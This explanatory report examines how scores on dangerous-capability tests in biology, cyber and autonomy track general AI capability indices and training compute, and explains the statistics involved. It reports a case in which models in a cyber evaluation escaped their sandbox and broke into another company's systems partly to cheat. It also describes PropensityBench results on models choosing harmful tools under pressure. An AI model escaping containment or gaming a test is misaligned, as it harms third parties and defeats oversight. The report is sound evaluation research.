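# How Closely Dangerous-Capability Scores Track General AI Capability

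## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do in a field where the ability could help cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests mainly in biology, offensive cyber operations (breaking into computer systems) and autonomy (completing long tasks without a person steering). A model's result on such a test is its hazard score, and a higher score always means a more capable model.

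Researchers also test the same models on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and some combine the results into a general capability index, with one number per model. We might expect the two kinds of score to rise together, since a model that reasons well about chemistry homework probably reasons well about other chemistry too. How closely they rise together has to be measured, and it could differ between hazardous fields.

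### The tests on the hazard side

The cheapest dangerous-capability evaluation is a knowledge test, usually in multiple-choice form. A computer can grade the answers, and the score is the percentage correct. Blind guessing earns about 25% on four-choice questions. LAB-Bench is a similar test, but its questions cover ordinary, non-hazardous biology research, such as how to interpret a figure from a paper. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists it among the common benchmarks for biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models in the same way.

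In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools, such as a command line, and the tester checks whether it reached the goal. SWE-bench, a standard example in autonomy testing, uses real bug reports from public software projects, and the model has to change the code to fix the bug. Cyber evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must find a hidden piece of text on a practice computer with deliberate security holes. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that these exercises reflect only limited aspects of real cyber threats. Autonomy tests have a similar gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed studies of models completing coding and technical tasks on their own, and judged it plausible but unvalidated that the same skill would carry over to dangerous work.

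The third form, the uplift study, measures people's performance. Researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare the results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks included using a micropipette and keeping a cell culture alive. All participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models of the day.

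Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides the field a little differently, into automated assessments, human uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model interactively for harmful abilities. Red-teaming matters a good deal to developers, but it contributes little to a statistical comparison because the experts adapt each open-ended session to the model and seldom produce a number that can be compared with another model's. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so few models go through one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants could also switch freely between the models of three companies, so the result can't be attributed to any single model. Evidence on how hazard scores track general capability therefore comes almost entirely from knowledge tests and agent tasks.

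### General capability and training compute

Dangerous-capability scores are compared with two quantities. The first is a general capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. The second is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Compute is attractive as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Regulators like it for much the same reason. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act uses compute as a stand-in for advanced capability when it singles out models that may pose "systemic risks". But compute is an input, and two developers can use the same amount and get models of different quality because one had better data or methods. The training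 total also leaves out the computation a model uses later, while it works on an answer.

### What a correlation measures

A scatter plot of the two scores has one point for each model, with general capability on the horizontal axis and the hazard score on the vertical axis. If the points tend to rise from left to right, the scores are positively correlated. Two statistics measure this correlation.

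The Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line. For each model, take the distance of its general score *x* from the average of all the models, and the distance of its hazard score *y* from the average hazard score. Multiply the two distances, add up the products, and scale the total so that it must fall between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

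Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and Σ means "add up over all models". A value of 1 means every point lies exactly on a rising line, −1 means every point lies exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend. The steepness of the line does not affect the value.

The Spearman correlation, often written ρ, applies the same formula to each model's rank on each test (first, second, third) instead of its score. A value of 1 means that the two tests put the models in exactly the same order, even if the relationship between their scores is not a straight line.

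Spearman and Pearson correlations can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose five models have general scores of 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150, and hazard scores of 10, 12, 15, 25 and 60%. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so Spearman is 1, but Pearson is only 0.86 because the hazard scores rise slowly and then sharply. If the two models with the highest general scores swapped hazard scores, Spearman would fall to 0.9 and Pearson to 0.60. A study that reports only one of these correlations omits information, especially when the strongest models are the main concern.

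*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own measure of model capability to track what AI services cost for a given quality. This measure has a Spearman correlation of 0.930 with Epoch's index across 504 models. Its correlation with a public leaderboard of human preferences is −0.700, which is negative only because the best model on the leaderboard has rank 1, the lowest number. The paper acknowledges that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such checks, so a high correlation between two tests of AI models is fairly ordinary.

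The square of Pearson's *r* measures how much one score helps in predicting the other. The straight line that best fits the points predicts each model's hazard score from its general score, and the gap between the actual and predicted hazard scores is the model's residual. *r* squared is the share of the variance in hazard scores (their average squared distance from the mean) that the line accounts for. That share is 49% when *r* is 0.7 and 81% when *r* is 0.9.

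Even when *r* is 0.9, predictions of hazard scores from general scores are less accurate than the correlation seems to suggest. The general score leaves 19% of the variance in hazard scores unexplained. Variance is in squared units, so the typical error is the square root of that share, or about 44% of the error from guessing the average every time. If hazard scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the predictions will typically be off by about 9. That may be accurate enough to rank a few hundred models, but it may well not be accurate enough to decide whether one particular model has crossed a danger threshold.

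### Why the strength of the link matters

Developers already rely on the link between general and dangerous capabilities to decide how much testing a model needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers skip the dangerous-capability assessment for models below a compute threshold, unless the model is specialised, such as one trained mostly on biological sequences. They typically also skip it for models they expect to score well below the best models on general reasoning benchmarks, and the Forum considers this early screening sufficient evidence of lower risk. To compare a new model with older ones, the Forum also recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about high-risk fields without testing each one exhaustively.

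If hazard scores closely follow general capability, a developer or regulator can use a quick general index to judge when the slower hazard tests are due. Automated benchmarks take days, tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm can take a couple of weeks, and a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran takes months to plan and carry out.

An unnecessary test wastes money, but a missed capability may reach the public, so the Forum's report says developers may prefer to test too many models. Screening therefore depends especially on catching models with modest general scores and unexpectedly high hazard scores. A few such models can exist even when the overall correlation is high. The report adds that extrapolation is less reliable near a threshold of concern, where a small benchmark gain could correspond to real progress towards that threshold.

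If dangerous-capability scores track general capability only loosely, each hazardous field needs its own tests, and the familiar benchmarks will not provide them. Prandi and colleagues used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to evaluate. None of the questions addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A test can still predict a skill it does not cover, as physics grades partly predict chemistry grades, but anyone who relies on these benchmarks for reassurance about autonomy is relying entirely on a correlation between the skills they test and the ones they don't.

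A developer may also want a model that is useful for research but poor at hazardous tasks, which is possible only if the two abilities can be separated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, gives priority to filters that keep weapons-relevant material out of training data. It also prioritizes forms of "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training) that resist attempts to restore that knowledge. Both methods assume that developers can remove some hazardous ability without losing much of the useful ability. If the two were inseparable, a developer could lower the hazard only by building a weaker model.

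### Ability, willingness and risk

A hazard score is meant to measure what a model can do. Whether the model will use that ability for a harmful purpose or refuse is a separate question, as is the danger to the public. Prandi and colleagues describe a similar distinction in the EU's Code of Practice: capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are what the setting where people use it makes possible.

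*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studies models' willingness to act harmfully separately from their ability to do so. The researchers gave models a task and two simulated tools that would each accomplish it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors, and the researchers applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because either tool would do the job, the choice between them revealed little about skill. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when its name made the harm plain and in 59.3% when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, though the model's abilities were the same in both conditions. Across models, the researchers report that general capability is largely decoupled from the tendency to choose safely. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested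 twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and likewise found that models with comparable hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted attempts to extract it.

Evaluators try to keep refusals out of ability scores because a model that declines a question can look as if it doesn't know the answer. Some developers keep versions of their models with reduced safety restrictions just for testing. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a programme statement from a security organisation that brings biology evaluators together, says that a test of safeguards gives evidence about the safeguards but not about whether the underlying model lacks the ability. It adds that none of the three methods, capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies, measures biological risk directly.

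Risk depends on who is using the model and what else that person needs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the actor's resources to a ladder. AI can add rungs such as information, code or troubleshooting, but not a laboratory or enriched uranium. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same argument about biology. It describes a series of steps in which the hardest remaining one limits the chance of success, so large gains in information may change little while physical and hands-on barriers remain.

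Two uplift studies partly support this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight groups of biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a novice. In Hong and colleagues' trial in a physical laboratory, by contrast, 5.2% of participants with models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. Only nine participants completed the sequence, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. Still, the contrast between the two studies is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger.

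A model can go from passing a test to causing harm much more directly in cyber offence than in biology, because the work happens entirely on computers. The same hazard score would therefore not carry the same risk in both fields. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, partly to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

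Even a strong correlation across models does not show how training one skill affects another. Among schoolchildren of different ages, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, not because either affects the other. Release date plays a similar role for AI models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, capability has a Spearman correlation of 0.880 with release date across 757 models, and newer models tend to differ from older ones in compute, data and training methods. Almost any two skills that developers have improved over the same years will therefore correlate, even if neither affects the other. To learn whether better programming makes a model better at breaking into computers, or whether removing virology from the training data makes it worse at medicine, researchers have to change only that part of training and compare the result with an otherwise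 identical model. A strong correlation may mean that two abilities rest on the same underlying skill, but it may also mean that few developers have yet tried to raise one while holding down the other.

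## How is general capability turned into a single number?

To correlate hazard scores with general capability, researchers need one number for each model's general capability, and no single test supplies it. They have a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of its cells are usually empty because nobody runs every model on every test. Principal component analysis turns a table into one number per model by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fits a curve that links the two. The ECI uses item response theory.

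### Principal component analysis

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a capability score to test whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety mostly measure capability. They applied principal component analysis to the results of several dozen language models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

The first step is to standardise each column in the table of scores by subtracting the column's average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. Each benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a benchmark with widely spread scores has no more influence than one with bunched scores. The standardised table, A, has n rows (models) and m columns (benchmarks).

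Next, compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of benchmarks and put the results in a square table R, the correlation matrix:

R = AᵀA / n

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. An eigenvector of R is a list of m weights, v, such that multiplying v by R only scales it by a factor λ, called the eigenvalue.

Rv = λv

The eigenvector with the largest λ gives the first principal component. Of all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, it gives the weighted sum that varies most across the models, and λ is the variance of that sum. A model's general score is the sum of its standardised results, each multiplied by the matching weight. The vector Av contains the scores of all the models.

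Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance in the table is m. The first component accounts for λ/m of it.

An invented example with three benchmarks gives a feel for the sizes. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7, the three weights are equal, at about 0.58 each, and λ is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4. The first component then accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance. If the benchmarks had no correlation at all, λ would be 1 and the share 33%, which is just what any one test contributes to a set of three. More generally, when all m benchmarks have the same correlation r with one another, the share is

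λ/m = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

and with many benchmarks this is close to r itself.

The resulting scores have no fixed zero. In Ren and colleagues' set, the large Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scores 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scores −7.56, but 0 is only the average of the models in that set, and adding a few stronger ones would lower every other model's score. Principal component analysis also needs a score for every model on every test. This makes it very hard to compare models over many years, because a test that an old model can partly solve is usually too easy for a new one.

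### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gets round the problem of missing results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out its method. They start from the idea that a model's score on a benchmark rises steadily with its capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard for the model (the score stays near 0%) or far too easy (it stays near 100%). An S-shaped logistic curve has this form:

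predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145. On ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles and has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems and has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal ability much better, but over a narrower range.

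On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.15, a model with an ECI of 160 has a predicted score of about 82%, because C − D is 10 and the exponent is −1.5. If the model actually scores 50%, its residual is −32 percentage points. The curve predicts 50% for a model with an ECI of 150, so on this benchmark the model performs like one that is 10 ECI points weaker overall.

The size of an ECI point is a convention. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying both by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared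 in September 2024. At that rate, the 10-point shortfall in the example corresponds to eight or nine months of progress at the frontier.

### How models that took different tests share one scale

Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark if other models link the benchmarks they took. In another invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.15. Model 1 takes only the easier benchmark and scores 18%, so its capability is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. Model 2 scores 82% on the same benchmark, so it is 10 points above the difficulty and 20 points above Model 1. Model 2 also scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals Model 2's capability. Model 3 takes only the harder benchmark and scores 82%, so it is 10 points above Model 2 and 30 points above Model 1.

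With real data, the slopes are also unknown, and different chains of comparison give slightly different answers. A computer therefore adjusts every C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that filled about a fifth of the table. They left out models with three or fewer results because such models do little to connect the benchmarks and their own capability estimates would be unreliable.

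The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so any rise in the ECI with training compute would be a finding about AI models rather than a product of how the index is built. The choice of benchmarks matters much more. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that, under the method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding any information.

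Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain, so screening by general capability could miss them. The ECI can also overstate a model's general capability if its developer tuned it to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively.

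### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues used least squares. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty to discourage extreme values. This gave one best estimate of each model's capability.

Epoch AI replaced this in November 2026 with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, with probabilities across the range. The formula for the curve is the same. A model's ECI is now the average of its plausible values, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. The intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because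 Epoch AI fixes their values.

A Bayesian fit needs a starting assumption, or prior, about every unknown. Epoch AI uses wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, which favour no value within a very broad range. For slopes, the program uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes tend to vary, which makes the estimate for a benchmark with few results more stable.

The more consequential change concerns errors near the ends of the scale. Under least squares, a gap of 3 percentage points counts the same wherever it occurs. In the Bayesian fit, each benchmark has its own level of noise, σ, and the expected scatter around a predicted score μ is

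standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

For a benchmark with σ = 0.1, the expected scatter is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, but only about 3 at 98%. A 3-point miss near the top therefore counts about as much as a 10-point miss in the middle. This makes sense because a small difference in score near the top can correspond to a large difference in ability. On the invented benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.15, a model with an ability of 174 should score about 97%. If it scores 95%, the curve puts its ability near 170, about 4 points lower. Near 50%, the same difference in score would shift its ability by less than 1 point.

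Perfect scores cause trouble for the same reason. No finite capability gives a predicted score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On the invented benchmark, 99.9% corresponds to a capability of 196, whereas 99% would correspond to 181. A model's other results would reduce the effect on its overall ECI, but the choice is arbitrary and affects the strongest models most. Tim H (2026) raised this objection in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* within two weeks of the change. Epoch AI's entry rule limits the problem a little by requiring each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

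The scale has a similar weakness at the bottom. When a benchmark is new and hard, nearly every model scores close to zero, so the scores give little basis for estimating its difficulty. Ho and colleagues thought their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high for this reason. Hazard tests can have the same problem if developers design them to stay ahead of current models.

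### An index for a single domain

The same curves can measure how a model performs in one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the procedure for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit, discards every result outside the field, and re-estimates only C, by least squares, for each model with at least two benchmarks in the field. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

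The gap between a model's domain index and its general ECI is in effect a residual, expressed in ECI points and averaged over several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a staff page that lists his analyses, gives an example from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 and a mathematics index of 170, meaning that it performed on mathematics benchmarks like a model with a general ECI of 170. Its software engineering index was 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, at 164, but a higher software engineering index, at 167, so comparing their general ECIs would have given the wrong answer about which model was better at software engineering.

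Domain indices cannot show whether a whole field is improving faster than general capability. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every domain because Epoch AI sets the scale that way, even if the real improvement was much larger in mathematics than in programming. A domain index can still show that one model or one developer's models are unusually strong in a field, or that a model has made a sudden jump there.

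A general index and a domain index may also agree partly because they share benchmarks. Epoch AI builds its mathematics and software indexes from benchmarks already in the general ECI, so a high score on a mathematics benchmark raises both the mathematics index and the general ECI. Its Cyber ECI adds cybersecurity benchmarks from outside the general ECI, which had almost none. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, applies the ECI method to biology in its Bio Capabilities Index (BCI).

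### How well does one number fit?

Ren and colleagues found that the first principal component accounted for 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, and for 70.8% among 26 chat models. These shares depend closely on the average correlation between benchmarks. For the chat models, that average was 67.5% across twelve benchmarks, and if every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would account for 70.2% of the variance. The 70.8% figure therefore adds very little information beyond the average correlation.

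In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the same technique to the data behind the ECI, and the first component accounted for only about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted tests, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics problems. So the component still looks like general capability, but it explains less of the variance.

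The benchmarks explain part of the difference. All twelve of Ren and colleagues' benchmarks are text-based tests of knowledge and reasoning, whereas Epoch AI's set also included video questions, tasks on a computer desktop and a factory-building game. More varied tests correlate less with one another. Ren and colleagues also included some very small models, and tests consistently rank a model with half a billion parameters below one with 70 billion, which raises the correlations. Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight results on benchmarks created since 2023, so its models are probably closer together in ability.

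Missing data also matter, though the direction of their effect is hard to tell. Epoch AI filled each gap in its table with an estimate from the five most similar cases, which strengthens the correlations if the estimates are too regular and weakens them if they are poor. Each of the two shares describes only a particular collection of models and tests, so neither is the right figure for AI systems in general.

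In a separate analysis, Epoch AI avoided filled-in scores by comparing benchmarks two at a time, using only models tested on both. The median Spearman correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This suggests that a coding test predicts how models rank on a mathematics test almost as well as how they rank on another coding test. However, Epoch AI required only five models in common, so some of these correlations rest on very few models, and a single swap in rank can shift them noticeably.

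Correlations with the ECI itself were higher, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96, partly because each benchmark is used to calculate the index. Even so, a benchmark included in the index can correlate fairly weakly with it, as one did at only 0.46.

Ho and colleagues also checked the fit by comparing each model's actual scores with those predicted from its single capability number. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Those scores had helped determine the curves, so predictions would probably be worse for a new benchmark, such as a hazard test outside the index.

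### The dispute over the number of factors

Researchers also disagree about whether one dimension is enough. Factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, treats each test score as the result of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus measurement error. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival way to describe AI abilities, contrasts two analyses from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). Ilić found one. Epoch AI's principal component analysis falls in between, with one large component and a borderline one that mostly sets Anthropic's Claude models apart. To decide how many components to count, Epoch AI compared them with components from random tables of the same size. The remaining ones were no larger than chance would produce.

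The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to the models and tests that each study included. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every model in a study understands simple text about equally well, comprehension will not appear as a factor, however essential it is. Neither will an ability that every model lacks. Psychologists can look for the same factors over decades because human populations change slowly, but the population of AI models changes within months. Hacking skill could have been undetectable as a factor among the models of 2023 and a major source of variation three years later. An analysis of only mathematics and reasoning problems likewise cannot reveal a factor for anything else.

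The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each ability every question demands, and builds a profile of each model from the questions it gets right. It criticises the ECI for using a single dimension and for having a scale that shifts as models and benchmarks are added or removed. The second criticism has some merit, and Epoch AI itself says that values may shift slightly when new data arrive. But ranking models that took very different tests would still require deciding how much each of the 18 abilities should count.

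Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size rather than an ability. His statistical model allows size to influence several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and it accounts for measurement error. It predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on principal components. If Kearns is right, a correlation between the general score and a hazard score could arise mostly because larger models do better at both.

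Data can have one large component and still reflect several distinct abilities. For example, twelve benchmarks might fall into four categories of three, with a correlation of 0.79 between any two in the same category and 0.68 between any two in different categories, as in Epoch AI's medians. The largest eigenvalue would be 8.70, so the first component would account for 72.5% of the variance, about as much as in Ren and colleagues' chat models. The differences between the four categories would produce three more components, each accounting for only 4.5%. A researcher could reasonably use the first component alone to summarize the data, but include the other three to describe the structure of AI abilities.

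Each benchmark in this example correlates at 0.85 with the general score, which leaves about 27% of the benchmark's variance unexplained. If one of the four categories were a hazardous field, the large first component would not show how far a particular model departs from the general pattern in that field.

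## How closely does hazardous knowledge follow general capability and training compute?

Ren and colleagues built their capability score to compare other benchmarks with it. Most of those benchmarks concerned bias, truthfulness or resistance to misuse. One measured hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its scores had some of the strongest correlations in the study with both general capability and training compute.

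### The 2024 measurement

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), to measure hazardous knowledge and to check whether unlearning removes it. The test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning methods. The chemistry questions cover topics such as synthesis, purification and procuring materials.

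The standard way to score WMDP is to give the model a question with its answer options, read the probability it assigns to each option, and take the most probable one as its answer. Because the model doesn't write a response, a chat model has no chance to refuse, which makes the result a fairly clean measure of knowledge. Ren and colleagues used only open-weight models in their main analysis because these probabilities are hard to get from closed ones. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, and the chat models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters.

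Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the WMDP score and the general score (the first principal component), separately for base and chat models. They call this the capabilities correlation. They print the WMDP figures as negative numbers because they score every test so that higher means safer, and on WMDP the safer model is the one that knows less. With the sign reversed, a positive figure means that more capable models have more hazardous knowledge:

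| WMDP subject | With general capability, base models | With general capability, chat models | With training compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.908 | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The differences between the three subjects are too small to mean much. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval, by a standard approximation, is about 0.73 to 0.94 for biology and 0.61 to 0.91 for chemistry. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are independent and eight of the 26 belong to a single family, Qwen1.5. Chemistry has the lowest figure in this version of the study, but it is roughly level with the others in the conference proceedings version, where Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models and 14 general benchmarks and found 0.87 for biology, 0.86 for chemistry and 0.87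 for cybersecurity.

### How strong is a correlation of 0.87?

A correlation of 0.87 is high even for AI benchmarks. Among the chat models, the twelve general benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. For comparison, Ren and colleagues mention a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

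A closer comparison is with the general benchmarks used to calculate the general score. For the chat models, their correlations with that score average 0.83. The correlation is 0.83 for MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and 0.90 for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. WMDP's correlation is about as high, even though WMDP isn't used to calculate the score. It is also higher than GPQA's correlation of 0.78, although GPQA asks ordinary graduate-level science questions.

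Statistically, then, WMDP scores behaved like scores on a general knowledge exam. This is not very surprising, since *ICCU* describes the knowledge WMDP tests as overlapping substantially with ordinary training text. A model that learns more from that text will usually learn more of the hazardous part too.

But a correlation of 0.87 still leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, and the typical error is about half a standard deviation. Because these are rank correlations, that error amounts to nearly four places in a ranking of 26 models. Someone who knew only a model's rank in general capability could tell whether it was near the top or the bottom in hazardous knowledge, but could easily get its order among its neighbours wrong.

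The study's other cyber test correlated much more weakly with general capability. It comes from *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a suite of security tests from Meta, and measures whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities in programs. In the study's conference version, the correlation was 0.49 for chat models and 0.31 for base models, after the same reversal of sign. In the revised version, the figures are 0.50 and 0.38. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as low, which includes the base models' result in both versions.

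Practical skill may follow general capability less closely than knowledge does, because exploiting a program takes several correct steps, while answering a multiple-choice question takes one. But a test that is far too hard for most of the models also gives a weak correlation, since scores near zero are mostly noise. The models of early 2024 were poor at exploiting programs, and the figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

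Other parts of the suite do not measure hazardous ability. *LLMSecCode* (2024), a study of secure programming, describes one as a test of whether a model complies when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. On that test, the correlation between general capability and safer behaviour was −0.20 for base models and +0.40 for chat models. Ren and colleagues also found a difference between base and chat models when they used direct biochemical requests from HarmBench, a test of resistance to misuse. More capable base models were less likely to resist (−0.58), while chat models showed almost no relationship (−0.09). The correlation of 0.87 comes from tests of what a model knows, and hazardous subject matter alone does not produce it. Training models to refuse can change how their behaviour relates to general capability.

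### What has happened to WMDP since

The models Ren and colleagues studied predate the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Later models' scores are clustered near the top of the scale. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk assessment of many leading models, found that every frontier model scored well above human experts on the chemical-weapons knowledge test, and that scores were saturated across model families and sizes.

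Scores for individual models suggest that the test now separates them only slightly. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of the coding model CWM, compares it with three other open-weight models. On biology, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, Qwen3-Coder 83.2% and CWM 78.1%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Chemistry scores ranged from 64.6% to 76.5%, with margins above 4 points because there are only 408 questions.

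The first two models differ widely in general capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Llama 4 Maverick at 133 on the ECI and gpt-oss-120b at 141, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. Despite this gap of nearly 8 points, the two models showed no difference in hazardous biology knowledge. Refusals explain very little of this, because gpt-oss-120b declined only 0.6% of the biology questions.

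One possible reason is that gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model. The extra training in reasoning probably improves mathematics and programming more than recall of facts about pathogens. If so, the link between general capability and hazardous knowledge would have weakened as reasoning models spread. However, a single pair of models is weak evidence for this, and a test on which many models score in the mid-80s may have too few hard questions to reveal a real difference.

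Developers still use WMDP. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes chemistry scores from it and warns that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

### Separating hazardous questions from general science

A knowledge test labelled "hazardous" can consist mostly of ordinary science, which makes a high correlation with general capability almost certain. The FUSE study, in which Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, illustrates the problem. Their question bank holds 3,773 four-choice questions from a Chinese college-entrance exam, GPQA and a larger collection of science questions. They sorted the questions with a model's help and settled borderline cases by hand. They classed 3,469 questions as background science and only 304 as specific to a hazard. Of those 304, 138 asked for knowledge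 that would more directly enable harm.

Jin and colleagues estimate knowledge with a curve like the ECI's, but with a floor for guessing:

probability of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

θ is the model's knowledge and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose knowledge equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of getting it right. Within each subject, this estimate ranks the twelve models almost exactly as the plain percentage of correct answers does, so the percentages are enough for a comparison.

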